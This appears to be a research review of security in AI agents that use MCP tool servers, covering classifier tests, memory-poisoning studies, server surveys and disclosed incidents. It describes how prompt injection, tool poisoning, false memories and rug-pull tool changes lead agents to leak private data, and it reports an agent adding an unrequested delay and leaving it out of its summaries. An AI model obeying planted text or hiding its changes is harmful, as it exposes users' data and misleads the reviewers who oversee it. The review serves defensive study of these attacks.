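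This design relies on the user's messages being genuine. If a web page's advice appeared under the "user" role, the classifier would treat it as an instruction from the user. Anthropic describes how this problem can arise without an attacker. When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction appears to the second agent as a user message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the delegation, while the record still shows that an agent chose the task.

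Even with an accurate record, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. A false record of consent would give the classifier more of the evidence that already misleads it. Anthropic's published tests don't cover altered user messages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

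### Human approval

Unlike the other filters, a user who reads an approval prompt personally remembers the request, so a false turn is unlikely to convince them that they agreed to delete their own photos. A colleague or investigator has only the record, which may not show the alteration. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, none of the eight vulnerable plugins originally displayed the forged messages in the website owner's dashboard. The dashboards left out all system messages and showed the chatbot's original greeting even if a visitor had replaced it.

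Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main, and often the only, defence in MCP systems. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and showed each of them one prompt that asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. However, the prompts showed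 the command accurately, and people would presumably refuse less often if a prompt were misleading.

People seem to pay more attention to other kinds of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some may prefer a different plan.

### False memories in later sessions

If an agent saves a tool's text to memory, the text can affect later sessions, when the tool may no longer be connected. A classifier that scans only tool results will then miss the text, because the agent loads it as its own notes. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of manipulation, including inserting false memories, overwriting correct ones and making corrupted ones appear to come from trusted sources.

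Patlan and colleagues compared false memories with hostile tool results on four models from 2024 and 2025, using simulated cryptocurrency tasks. The more capable models resisted hostile tool results better, and these attacks almost never succeeded against the strongest one. False memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time, but they were already in place, so this figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them. Extra training on examples of false memories reduced their success rate against a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7% on simple tasks. Models can therefore learn to treat memory more cautiously, though the training examples came from the same field as the test.

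More recent work follows the false text from one session to the next. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added an instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of tasks:

| Memory system | Text entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
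|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

At least part of the instruction nearly always entered memory in four of the five systems, so most of the differences arose later. Graphiti, for example, returns short facts about how things are related, and these often omitted the instruction. Even when the text came back, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. These results are for text not tuned to the memory system, and tuning made the attacks more effective on all five.

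The memories were also empty at the start, which is unusual for an agent in regular use. In a separate test with mixed tasks, Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The effect on later tasks was weaker in all five systems than in the same test with an empty memory, and it disappeared in Letta. With Memora, the agent acted on the instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the sequences.

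*MemPoison* (2026) reports higher rates, with poisoned memory shifting 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal across ten agents without defences. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memory, so good results in ordinary tests are a poor guide to resistance to poisoning. Memory stores that kept text intact were the most vulnerable, and those that broke it into separate facts were less so.

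When memory products break text into facts, they can also turn a tentative remark into a settled fact and drop its source, as *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes. If a user said that the originals were "probably" safe to delete, the stored note might omit "probably". A later filter would then read a false record even though nobody had attacked the system. Extracting facts may therefore remove many hostile instructions but make those that remain look more reliable.

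False text can also have a delayed effect. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested four kinds of contamination on three older models. False preferences still influenced all three models' answers 20 turns later, when the test ended. In four of the 12 combinations of model and contamination type, the contamination had no effect at first but a consistent one by turn 20. A filter that examined only the first answer would have missed these cases.

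### Checks that don't rely on the altered record

A host can detect changes to its stored history by keeping a separate fingerprint of it, called a hash. Before each turn, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the saved one. Any change to the text produces a different hash. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom found that this method caught all 126 altered histories on each of two models and never flagged an unaltered one. This is expected because the check only compares hashes and doesn't involve the model. The check fails if the attacker also controls the saved hash. It also doesn't check whether the original text was true, so a false claim that entered through a tool result would pass.

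An intact conversation can also expose errors in an agent's notes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers changed notes at different points in tasks that the agent had otherwise completed successfully. When they altered the plan right after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false version to the end. When they altered a fact several steps after the agent established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. Hosts that delete old turns to save space remove this protection.

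In tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to attack Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 through hostile content succeeded when both of Claude Code's classifiers were active. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without these safeguards, so the result was mostly due to the models' own resistance. The attacks added hostile text but didn't change the user's messages, so the classifier still had an accurate record of what the user wanted.

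A filter could ignore the conversation history and examine only the proposed action. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that read only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic now applies this stricter approach to a few kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Under the classifier's rules, nothing in the conversation can justify approving these actions. A record of user consent shouldn't get them approved, whether it is real or false, so a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

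## Surveys of deployed tool servers

Surveys of real servers should help show how common hostile tools are, which the experiments could not measure. So far the surveys have found many weakly protected servers and almost no openly hostile ones, though weak protection is much easier to detect than hostility.

The surveys use "server" for several different things: a registry entry, which may not lead to a working program; a repository of source code that perhaps nobody runs; a package that users download; or a running service that answers requests over the internet. The most useful unit for judging risk would be an installation, meaning a server that someone has connected to an agent, but none of the surveys below counts installations.

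### A census of the official registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied every entry in MCP's official public registry, where developers publish servers under a fixed name. The August 2026 copy contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers, about two thirds, and excluded the rest from the security figures instead of assuming they were clean. To keep the work manageable, Kraishan took at most 40 files from each repository.

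A scanner then searched the code for 31 text patterns in eight threat classes. The patterns allow for exceptions, such as not counting a tool description as poisoning if it warns the model against obeying embedded instructions. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each class with findings, to measure precision (the share of findings that were real). Multiplying the observed share by the precision gives the corrected share.

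| Threat class | Patterns | Servers flagged | Share of 14,353 | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 4 | 1,373 | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned or unverified dependency | 3 | 425 | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing web requests | 3 | 191 | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 5 | 152 | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 4 | 127 | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
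| Insecure handling of secrets | 3 | 99 | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 5 | 98 | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 4 | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The largest class covers code that accepts connections from any network, accepts requests from any website or switches authentication off. These are properties of the code, and an operator could still run it safely behind a firewall. An unpinned dependency is an outside package that the server uses in whatever version is current, so an outsider's update can change what the server does.

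About 11.1% of the scanned servers had at least one finding in a high-severity class, or roughly 7.6% after correction based on a hand check. One person did all the labelling, so the corrections depend on their judgment. The corrections are large for some classes, and without them command injection would look six times as common as the hand check suggests.

A repository's number of GitHub stars showed almost no correlation with its number of findings, so popularity alone gives users little help in avoiding bad servers. When Kraishan compared servers with similar amounts of code and of similar age, the more popular ones had somewhat fewer findings.

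### Suspected poisoning and token passthrough

The census found no tool poisoning. Kraishan gives an upper limit of 0.027% of servers, or about four, for poisoning that the scanner's four patterns can recognise. This limit is probably too low, because the patterns apply only to tool definitions, and the scanner recovered definitions from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories, the same calculation gives about 0.09%. Neither limit covers instructions in unusual wording, and the study could not measure how well the patterns work because it had no findings to check.

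The result suggests that the registry is not full of copies of the published demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence that careful attackers are absent, because they would avoid the phrases that scanners look for.

The scanner flagged token passthrough, in which a server forwards a credential that was not issued for its use, in 98 servers. At the measured precision, about 77 of these would be real. The true number may be far higher. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found two real problems, both token passthrough, a rate of 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 5.9%). The scan covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were representative, the scanner would have missed problems in more than 1,000 files even at the low end of that interval.

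### Changes between versions

Kraishan compared each version with the next for the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, using the three things the registry records: a short description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote services. At least one of these changed in 4,547 servers (51.1%), and 40.6% of the servers had what the study calls a silent change, in which the meaning or destination changed but the identifiers did not.

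Neither figure counts changed tools, because the registry used for the census doesn't store tool definitions. Most of the silent changes were edits to a server's description, and even a corrected typo counts as one. The description is a summary of the server, limited by the registry to 100 characters, and is separate from the tool definitions that a model reads.

A more worrying change affected 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900), which kept their registry name but moved a remote service to a different host. Kraishan considers this the nearest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but assumes that most were routine moves. The registry doesn't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A client that saved the old address would keep using it, so the risk falls on new users and on clients that look the address up again.

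Servers on expired domains create a similar problem, because a new owner of the domain could answer in the old server's place. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX Security examined 15,465 publicly listed servers and found some on expired domains. It also found that the marketplaces did no vetting.

The 51.1% figure also makes the registry seem less stable than it is. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that three quarters of the entries never changed. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. The census's 4,547 servers are 21% of all 21,643, which is close to the share of Bharti's servers that changed in some field, about 25%. The match is only rough because the two studies cover different periods and fields.

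Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical user's review was out of date the same day. This doesn't follow, because developers often publish several versions on the first day, before most users have installed anything.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The comparison did not control for code size, and the patterns had more chances to match in larger programs. Frequent changes may be a reason to look at a server more closely, but the census provides no evidence that they cause weaknesses.

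Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published package versions in *MCPEvol-Bench*. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. These servers were unusually active projects, averaging 18 versions each compared with about three in the registry. Even so, the result shows that changing tool definitions is a normal part of maintenance, so a client that warned its user about every change would mostly report ordinary updates.

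A tool can also change without a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed behavior while every server's recorded version stayed the same, so comparing version numbers would not have detected the changes.

### Misused cryptography

MCP leaves developers to add their own cryptography, for example to sign messages or protect stored passwords. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, examined the source code of 9,403 servers for cryptographic mistakes. Their tool translates code from several programming languages into a common form, traces keys and other sensitive data through it, and checks the result against established rules.

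Only 720 of the servers contained cryptographic code, and 19.7% of those (about 142, or 1.5% of the whole collection) misused it. The misuses include secret keys written directly into the code and login tokens built on MD5, an outdated method that attackers can defeat. A forged login token would let a stranger act under another user's name, and the server would log the stranger's actions as that user's.

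Some of the flagged mistakes may never occur in practice. The tool also checks for harmful combinations of functions that a model could create at run time, such as using one function to turn a password into a weak key and another to encrypt a file. Whether a model would combine them depends on what users ask for. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the code's purpose also matters, since MD5 is acceptable for detecting accidental damage to a file but unsafe for storing a password.

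The other 8,683 servers are not necessarily safer. Many don't need their own cryptography, but the study can't show how many should have used it and didn't.

### Servers open to the internet

Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, scanned the internet to find out which MCP servers were running, something source code cannot show. *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that, as of 28 April 2026, the scan had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses. Censys' software queried each service for what it offered but never called a tool.

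By 6 May the total had passed 21,000. The scan had begun only on 24 April, so much of this increase probably came from finding services that already existed. Earlier counts were far lower. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 exposed servers, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that another, Bitsight, had found roughly 1,000 without authorisation in December 2025. The companies searched in different ways, so these totals don't show how fast the number of servers grew.

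There were also more services than distinct products. One address hosted 177 services, and 42.6% of all services offered exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Another 9.1% offered no tools.

Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools. It classed 687 as giving control over a computer, including about 90 with a tool whose name suggested that it ran commands. Another 642 appeared to offer memory for AI agents. Anyone able to write to one of these memory services could plant false memories directly, but Censys did not test whether any of them accepted changes from strangers.

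Names and descriptions can make a service look more or less dangerous than it is. One self-described malicious service had hidden instructions in its tool descriptions, but Censys judged it to be a teaching example. Another seemed to reveal a company's passwords and keys but was most likely a decoy for catching intruders. A text scanner would probably have reported both as serious findings.

### How many servers require authentication

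The Censys scan does not show what share of servers lack authentication, because a service that properly required a login would not have listed its tools for the scanner. Researchers tried to measure that share in three other surveys.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and kept those that answered as MCP servers. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, used live checks by AllMCPs, a directory of servers.

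| Survey | What it counted | Total | No authentication | OAuth | Fixed token or API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Live servers found by search engines | 7,973 | 40.6% | 30.5% | 29.0% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Live servers that underwent testing | 414 | – | 8.2% | – |
| Aleinikov, November 2026 | Remote servers in one directory | 8,774 | 53% | 34% | 6% |

The two surveys drew on different populations, so the rise from 40.6% to 53% isn't evidence that security got worse. The directory's figure also counts servers that list their tools to anyone, and some of those may still require a login to use them. Not every server needs a login, since some, such as a public weather service, may have nothing to protect.

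Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Some of these use an API key, so the share with no protection is lower. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and Aleinikov found 66%. Padilla's figure may be so much higher because servers that strangers can access are easier to test.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every implementation. They started with 2,428 servers and excluded those that didn't let new clients register automatically, those that didn't work, and 316 with strict company access controls. The sample therefore leaves out some of the servers most likely to have careful administrators.

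### Which protocol version servers use

No survey appears to have measured what share of servers has adopted the July 2026 revision of MCP. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that the four main development kits and Cloudflare's kit for building agents supported it by the end of the first day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* describes other companies announcing support within days. Developers could therefore adopt the revision quickly, but a server keeps its old behaviour until its operator updates it.

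The older figures are also doubtful. In the Censys scan, 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version, which Censys called the latest. Two later versions, from June and November 2025, already existed and together accounted for 1.7%. Under the handshake rules of the time, a server had to agree to the version a client proposed if it supported that version. If the scanner proposed the March 2025 version, even a fully updated server would have reported it. The scan may therefore show which version servers would accept, with little indication of the newest one they could use.

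Zhou and colleagues recognised MCP servers by a handshake that the July revision of the protocol removed. A survey that still relies on it will miss servers that support only the new version.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 clean servers and 20 malicious ones. It catches all 20, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, which is 100 servers. The share of alerts that are false is:

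100 / (100 + 20) = 83%

If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean servers, five out of six of its alerts are false, because clean servers are so much more common than malicious ones. If only two servers were malicious, 98% of the alerts would be false.

Real scanners can do much worse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in an offline mode that relies on fixed text rules. The scanner detected 15.9% of tampered cases and wrongly flagged 16.3% of clean ones. In the example above, those rates would produce 1,630 false alerts and about three correct ones. Since the scanner flagged clean and tampered cases about equally often, an alert would not be evidence of tampering. The scanner missed reworded instructions and changes to a tool's program logic. Another scanner, or the same one in a different mode, could do better.

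Scanners also differ in what they flag as risky. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The study found this signal unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

Searches for accidental flaws have the same difficulty. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 repositories, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. The company estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) had far better results with a system that also considers how tools on the same server could work together. The system produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and when the researchers tested 150 reports from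 100 of the servers, they reproduced 124 (83%) in an isolated environment. One server can account for many reports, so 27,123 is not the number of vulnerable servers.

Even a confirmed flaw doesn't show whether the developer intended harm. A malicious developer and a beginner taking a shortcut could write identical code that forwards a user's token.

### Servers that surveys miss

Many of the servers that surveys find are short-lived or little used. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurements and could not find 41.6% of them three days later. Liu and colleagues checked remote servers from one hosting platform every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star on GitHub. A percentage of servers counts short-lived and little-used servers the same as widely used ones.

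These surveys mostly miss private servers. An internet scan can't reach a program on a user's laptop or inside a company's network, and a registry lists only what developers choose to publish. Private servers may well be better protected than public ones, but they are also more likely to hold data worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. The exception was an internal company system that its owner had left open by mistake, which gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

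## Incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

Public case reports show what happens when an agent uses a weakly protected server, which surveys that count such servers seldom do. In some reports, researchers attacked their own test accounts and harmed nobody. Others describe flaws that researchers reported to a vendor, usually before anyone is known to have exploited them. A smaller number involve real attackers.

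### Demonstrations by researchers

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave tool poisoning its name on 1 April 2025. The company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test six days later, in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's definition after the user approved it. The new definition caused the agent to send WhatsApp messages to a different recipient, with the user's chat history included.

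The agent never had to call the hostile tool, so a log of tool calls would show only WhatsApp calls. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have stopped the attack, which worked through text alone. Cursor and Claude Desktop ask users to confirm each call, but the confirmation box showed a bare phone number and only the beginning of the message.

Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no hostile server. An ordinary WhatsApp message to the user was enough to make the agent leak contact information when it read recent chats. The researchers found this version harder to carry out and suggested that models may be less likely to follow instructions in tool results than in tool definitions. They reported no response from WhatsApp or the makers of either client.

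In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed a similar leak on GitHub, again using only genuine tools. The user had a public code repository and several private ones, and the agent could reach all of them through GitHub's official server. The researchers filed a bug report on the public repository, which anyone can do, and included instructions to the agent. They then asked the agent to look through the open reports. It read the private repositories and published some of their contents on the public one in a pull request (a proposed code change). The leaked details, which came from repositories set up for the demonstration, included a salary and a plan to move to South America.

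The server was connected to the user's account, so GitHub's records would presumably name the user as the person who published the data. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem. It recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. According to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers thought users could prevent the leak by checking each action, but suspected that many choose "always allow".

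In August 2025, GitHub introduced secret scanning for tool calls that involve public repositories, presenting it partly as protection against prompt injection (GitHub, 2025). The scan can catch an access token that a tool call would expose. It would probably have missed the salary and the relocation plan, which don't look like credentials.

MCP is meant to keep the full conversation away from servers. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, published on 23 April 2025, showed that a tool definition could cause the model to send it to a server. When a condition chosen by the attacker occurred, the model called the tool with the entire conversation as input, including results from other tools. The separation between the programs worked as designed, because the client only passed on a tool call.

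Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, argues that a careful attacker would prefer this attack to taking over the user's computer, because it attracts less attention and people often paste keys and passwords into chats. It gave no success rate and reported no vendor response. Among other measures, it recommends alerting users when a tool's description changes. Such an alert would have caught the WhatsApp attack but not this one, because the hostile text was present from the start.

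Later demonstrations used other kinds of text that agents trust. In April 2026 NVIDIA showed that a malicious software library could rewrite AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. OpenAI's agent Codex then added an unrequested delay to the user's program and didn't mention the delay in its summaries. A reviewer who relied on those summaries would have approved the code without knowing about the delay.

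OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library, according to daily.dev. This is fair regarding damage to the computer, because a malicious library can already run its own code there. But an ordinary compromised library doesn't usually get the developer's own assistant to write a misleading account of what changed.

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that connects to services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The model could treat text inside an object attached to a message as part of the user's own message, without the victim seeing that text.

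These reports generally describe a few successful runs without giving success rates, and some of the models are now old. Invariant Labs took its success against Claude 4 Opus, then very new, as evidence that safety training is not enough. In Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests, Claude Fable 5 resisted almost every hostile tool. The text used in the original GitHub attack might well fail against such a model, but strangers can still file bug reports and write more effective attacks in them.

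### Vulnerabilities reported to vendors

A flaw in a particular product usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and often a severity score out of 10. Two of the four flaws below have a documented fix.

| CVE number | Product | Made public | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor, a code editor | 5 August 2025 | 7.2 | Version 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-6515 | oatpp-mcp, a kit for building servers | 20 October 2025 | 6.8 | None listed |
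| CVE-2026-30615 | Windsurf, a code editor | April 2026 | "Critical" | None listed in April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-46555 | WhatsApp MCP Server | 20 July 2026 | 7.7 | Version 0.2.1 |

Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server when they first opened a project that used it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name and ignored later changes to the command that started it (*CVE-2025-54136*). Someone with permission to edit a shared project could change that command after a colleague had approved the server. Cursor would then run the new command on the colleague's computer, with the colleague's privileges, each time the colleague opened the project.

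The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released an update on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Cursor described it in a later advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space. Tenable found no exploitation of the flaw before its disclosure.

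The fix covers the command that starts a server, but the running program supplies the tool definitions, so a server can change them without changing the configuration file. Asking for approval again after every edit also produces more prompts, which may make users less likely to refuse a dangerous one, as Anthropic's experiment suggested.

Unlike the Cursor flaw, which let an attacker reuse an old approval, the flaw in oatpp-mcp let an outsider use someone else's connection. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, explains that oatpp-mcp issued predictable session identifiers. The server treated any request with a valid identifier as coming from the legitimate client and sent the answer to that client. JFrog calls this "prompt hijacking". In its demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing software package. Claude recommended one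 the attacker had chosen, and the server's real answer never reached the user.

Nobody had altered the user's request or the model. The false answer came from the right server, so a host that checked only which server had replied would have accepted it. MCP's rules already required session identifiers to be unique and cryptographically secure, so this is an implementation bug. It affects only servers that use one older type of connection and that the attacker can reach over a network.

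JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), the company's formal record of the flaw, sets no limit on the affected versions and lists no mitigation. The entry in GCVE (2025) includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded this assessment 20 minutes after the entry appeared, so it does not reflect any later exploitation. The flaw does not affect connections that use the July 2026 revision of MCP, because they have no sessions.

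The most contentious disclosure concerns local servers, which a host starts by running a command from its configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, criticised MCP's official development kits for running whatever command they receive. It found that many applications let outsiders supply that command. OX ran commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable.

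OX also listed ten affected products. Three had patches, six were listed only as "reported", and one had a warning. Two of the products are listed with the same CVE number, so the list has nine distinct numbers.

In most of the ten cases, the attacker enters the command through a web page or a request to the application, so the model's context isn't involved. Windsurf is an exception because its agent could edit its own MCP configuration. Hostile text that reached the agent could lead it to add a server, which then started without the user's approval. OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although in its more detailed account the user first copies a prompt from the attacker's website.

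OX proposed changing the kits to either let developers define a fixed set of commands for users to choose from or require them to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands are dangerous. Anthropic declined. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it said that running a command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design represents "a secure default". The makers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, also didn't consider the design a vulnerability. LangChain held application developers responsible for checking untrusted input, and Google called the behaviour of its Gemini CLI a known issue and offered no fix.

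Anthropic has a reasonable case. A function that starts a program needs to be told which program to start, and letting strangers choose would be unsafe in any software. Filters are also easy to get wrong. The agent-building product Flowise allowed only certain commands, and OX got past its filter in a single step. But the proposed flag would take developers very little effort to use and might have warned some who overlooked the danger. The decision was also no longer Anthropic's alone, because it had given the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX first made contact, according to Tom's Hardware.

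Some downstream vendors were slow to respond. OX notified the maintainers of LangFlow, which IBM owns, on 11 January 2026 and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

Invariant Labs had to mislead a model to send messages in a user's name, but the WhatsApp flaw of July 2026 made this possible with no model involved. The server included a local service that didn't check who was calling it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), any other program running under the same user account could read the user's files and send WhatsApp messages as the user, and recipients would have no reason to doubt who had sent them.

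### Attacks on real users

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server's developer had published it as a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, and passed it off as a product of the email service Postmark. The developer had copied Postmark's code and published a series of versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

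This attack didn't require the model to read any hostile instructions. The agent sent the email the user wanted, and the tool reported success. Even a complete record of the conversation on the host would not have shown the extra recipient, whose address would appear only in the email logs.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Other figures suggest a smaller incident. Paubox gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which probably includes harmless versions and automated downloads. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. By those dates, users had only two days to come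 to trust the package, whereas Koi warned of tools that work harmlessly for months before turning malicious.

Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation, but copies already installed kept working.

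In a similar impersonation in June 2026, a package on npm used almost the same name as the official MCP server for Postgres databases. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), the package sent the computer's name to an outside address during installation, before any agent could have called it.

The clearest real case of tool poisoning came from a worm in February 2026. *SANDWORM_MODE*, a copy of the first report by the security company Socket, describes at least 19 malicious npm packages. The worm stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages. It also installed an MCP server on each developer's computer and registered it with the developer's coding assistants. Three of the server's tool descriptions contained hidden instructions for the model to collect passwords and keys without informing the user.

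SecurityWeek and Endor Labs list the assistants the worm targeted as Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) lists Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many assistants followed the worm's instructions. The worm also searched for credentials directly, so a theft from an infected computer doesn't prove that an assistant followed them.

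npm removed the packages, and GitHub and Cloudflare took down the infrastructure behind them. CrowdStrike then investigated whether its security software could detect 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced some usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough for alerts to customers. Coding assistants and automated build systems also run commands, edit configuration files and publish packages, so much of the worm's activity looked like normal work. On developers' computers the worm waited two to four days before its main attack, and some companies may not keep records long enough to connect the two events.

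In August 2026 another worm, Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 440 npm packages and turned up in MCP's official registry. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) describes a registry entry for a cryptocurrency security server. The server's package was clean, and scanning it or its tool definitions would have found nothing. But the entry also linked to the server's source code on GitHub, where the attackers had infected the settings files for Claude Code and VS Code. Opening the project in either program could run the malware, which stole credentials and used them to spread.

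OX found this repository and four others with the same malware still online five days after the outbreak began. Two infected npm packages stayed available for three days. Google Cloud describes another malicious VS Code settings file, which its analysts linked to an attacker they already tracked, so this method isn't limited to one worm.

An attempted attack in October 2026 used the same kind of instruction file as NVIDIA's demonstration. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that a coding agent on a customer's computer started work in the Downloads folder, where it found an AGENTS.md file. The file contained an instruction to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

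*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company could not determine how the file had reached the folder. It also reports that a website can save such a file on a visitor's computer without a click, and that similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code in tests. A website is therefore a plausible source, but the customer's file could have arrived another way.

npm has removed function-color, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Removing one package doesn't stop an agent from obeying the next file, and Forever Security argues that no simple patch will, because developers designed these agents to follow instruction files. The shared format may also have widened the danger. KIberblick reports that Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026 for folders without an instruction file in its own format, so the same hostile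 file can now work on several companies' agents. David advises people never to start an agent in the Downloads folder or in any other folder they don't control.

### How the cases came to light

Case reports are good evidence that a particular failure is possible, and they often show how it was discovered. Koi's software detected a change in postmark-mcp's behaviour between versions. Forever Security was already monitoring the agent that tried to install function-color. In both cases the evidence was outside the conversation, in a package's code or an attempted installation.

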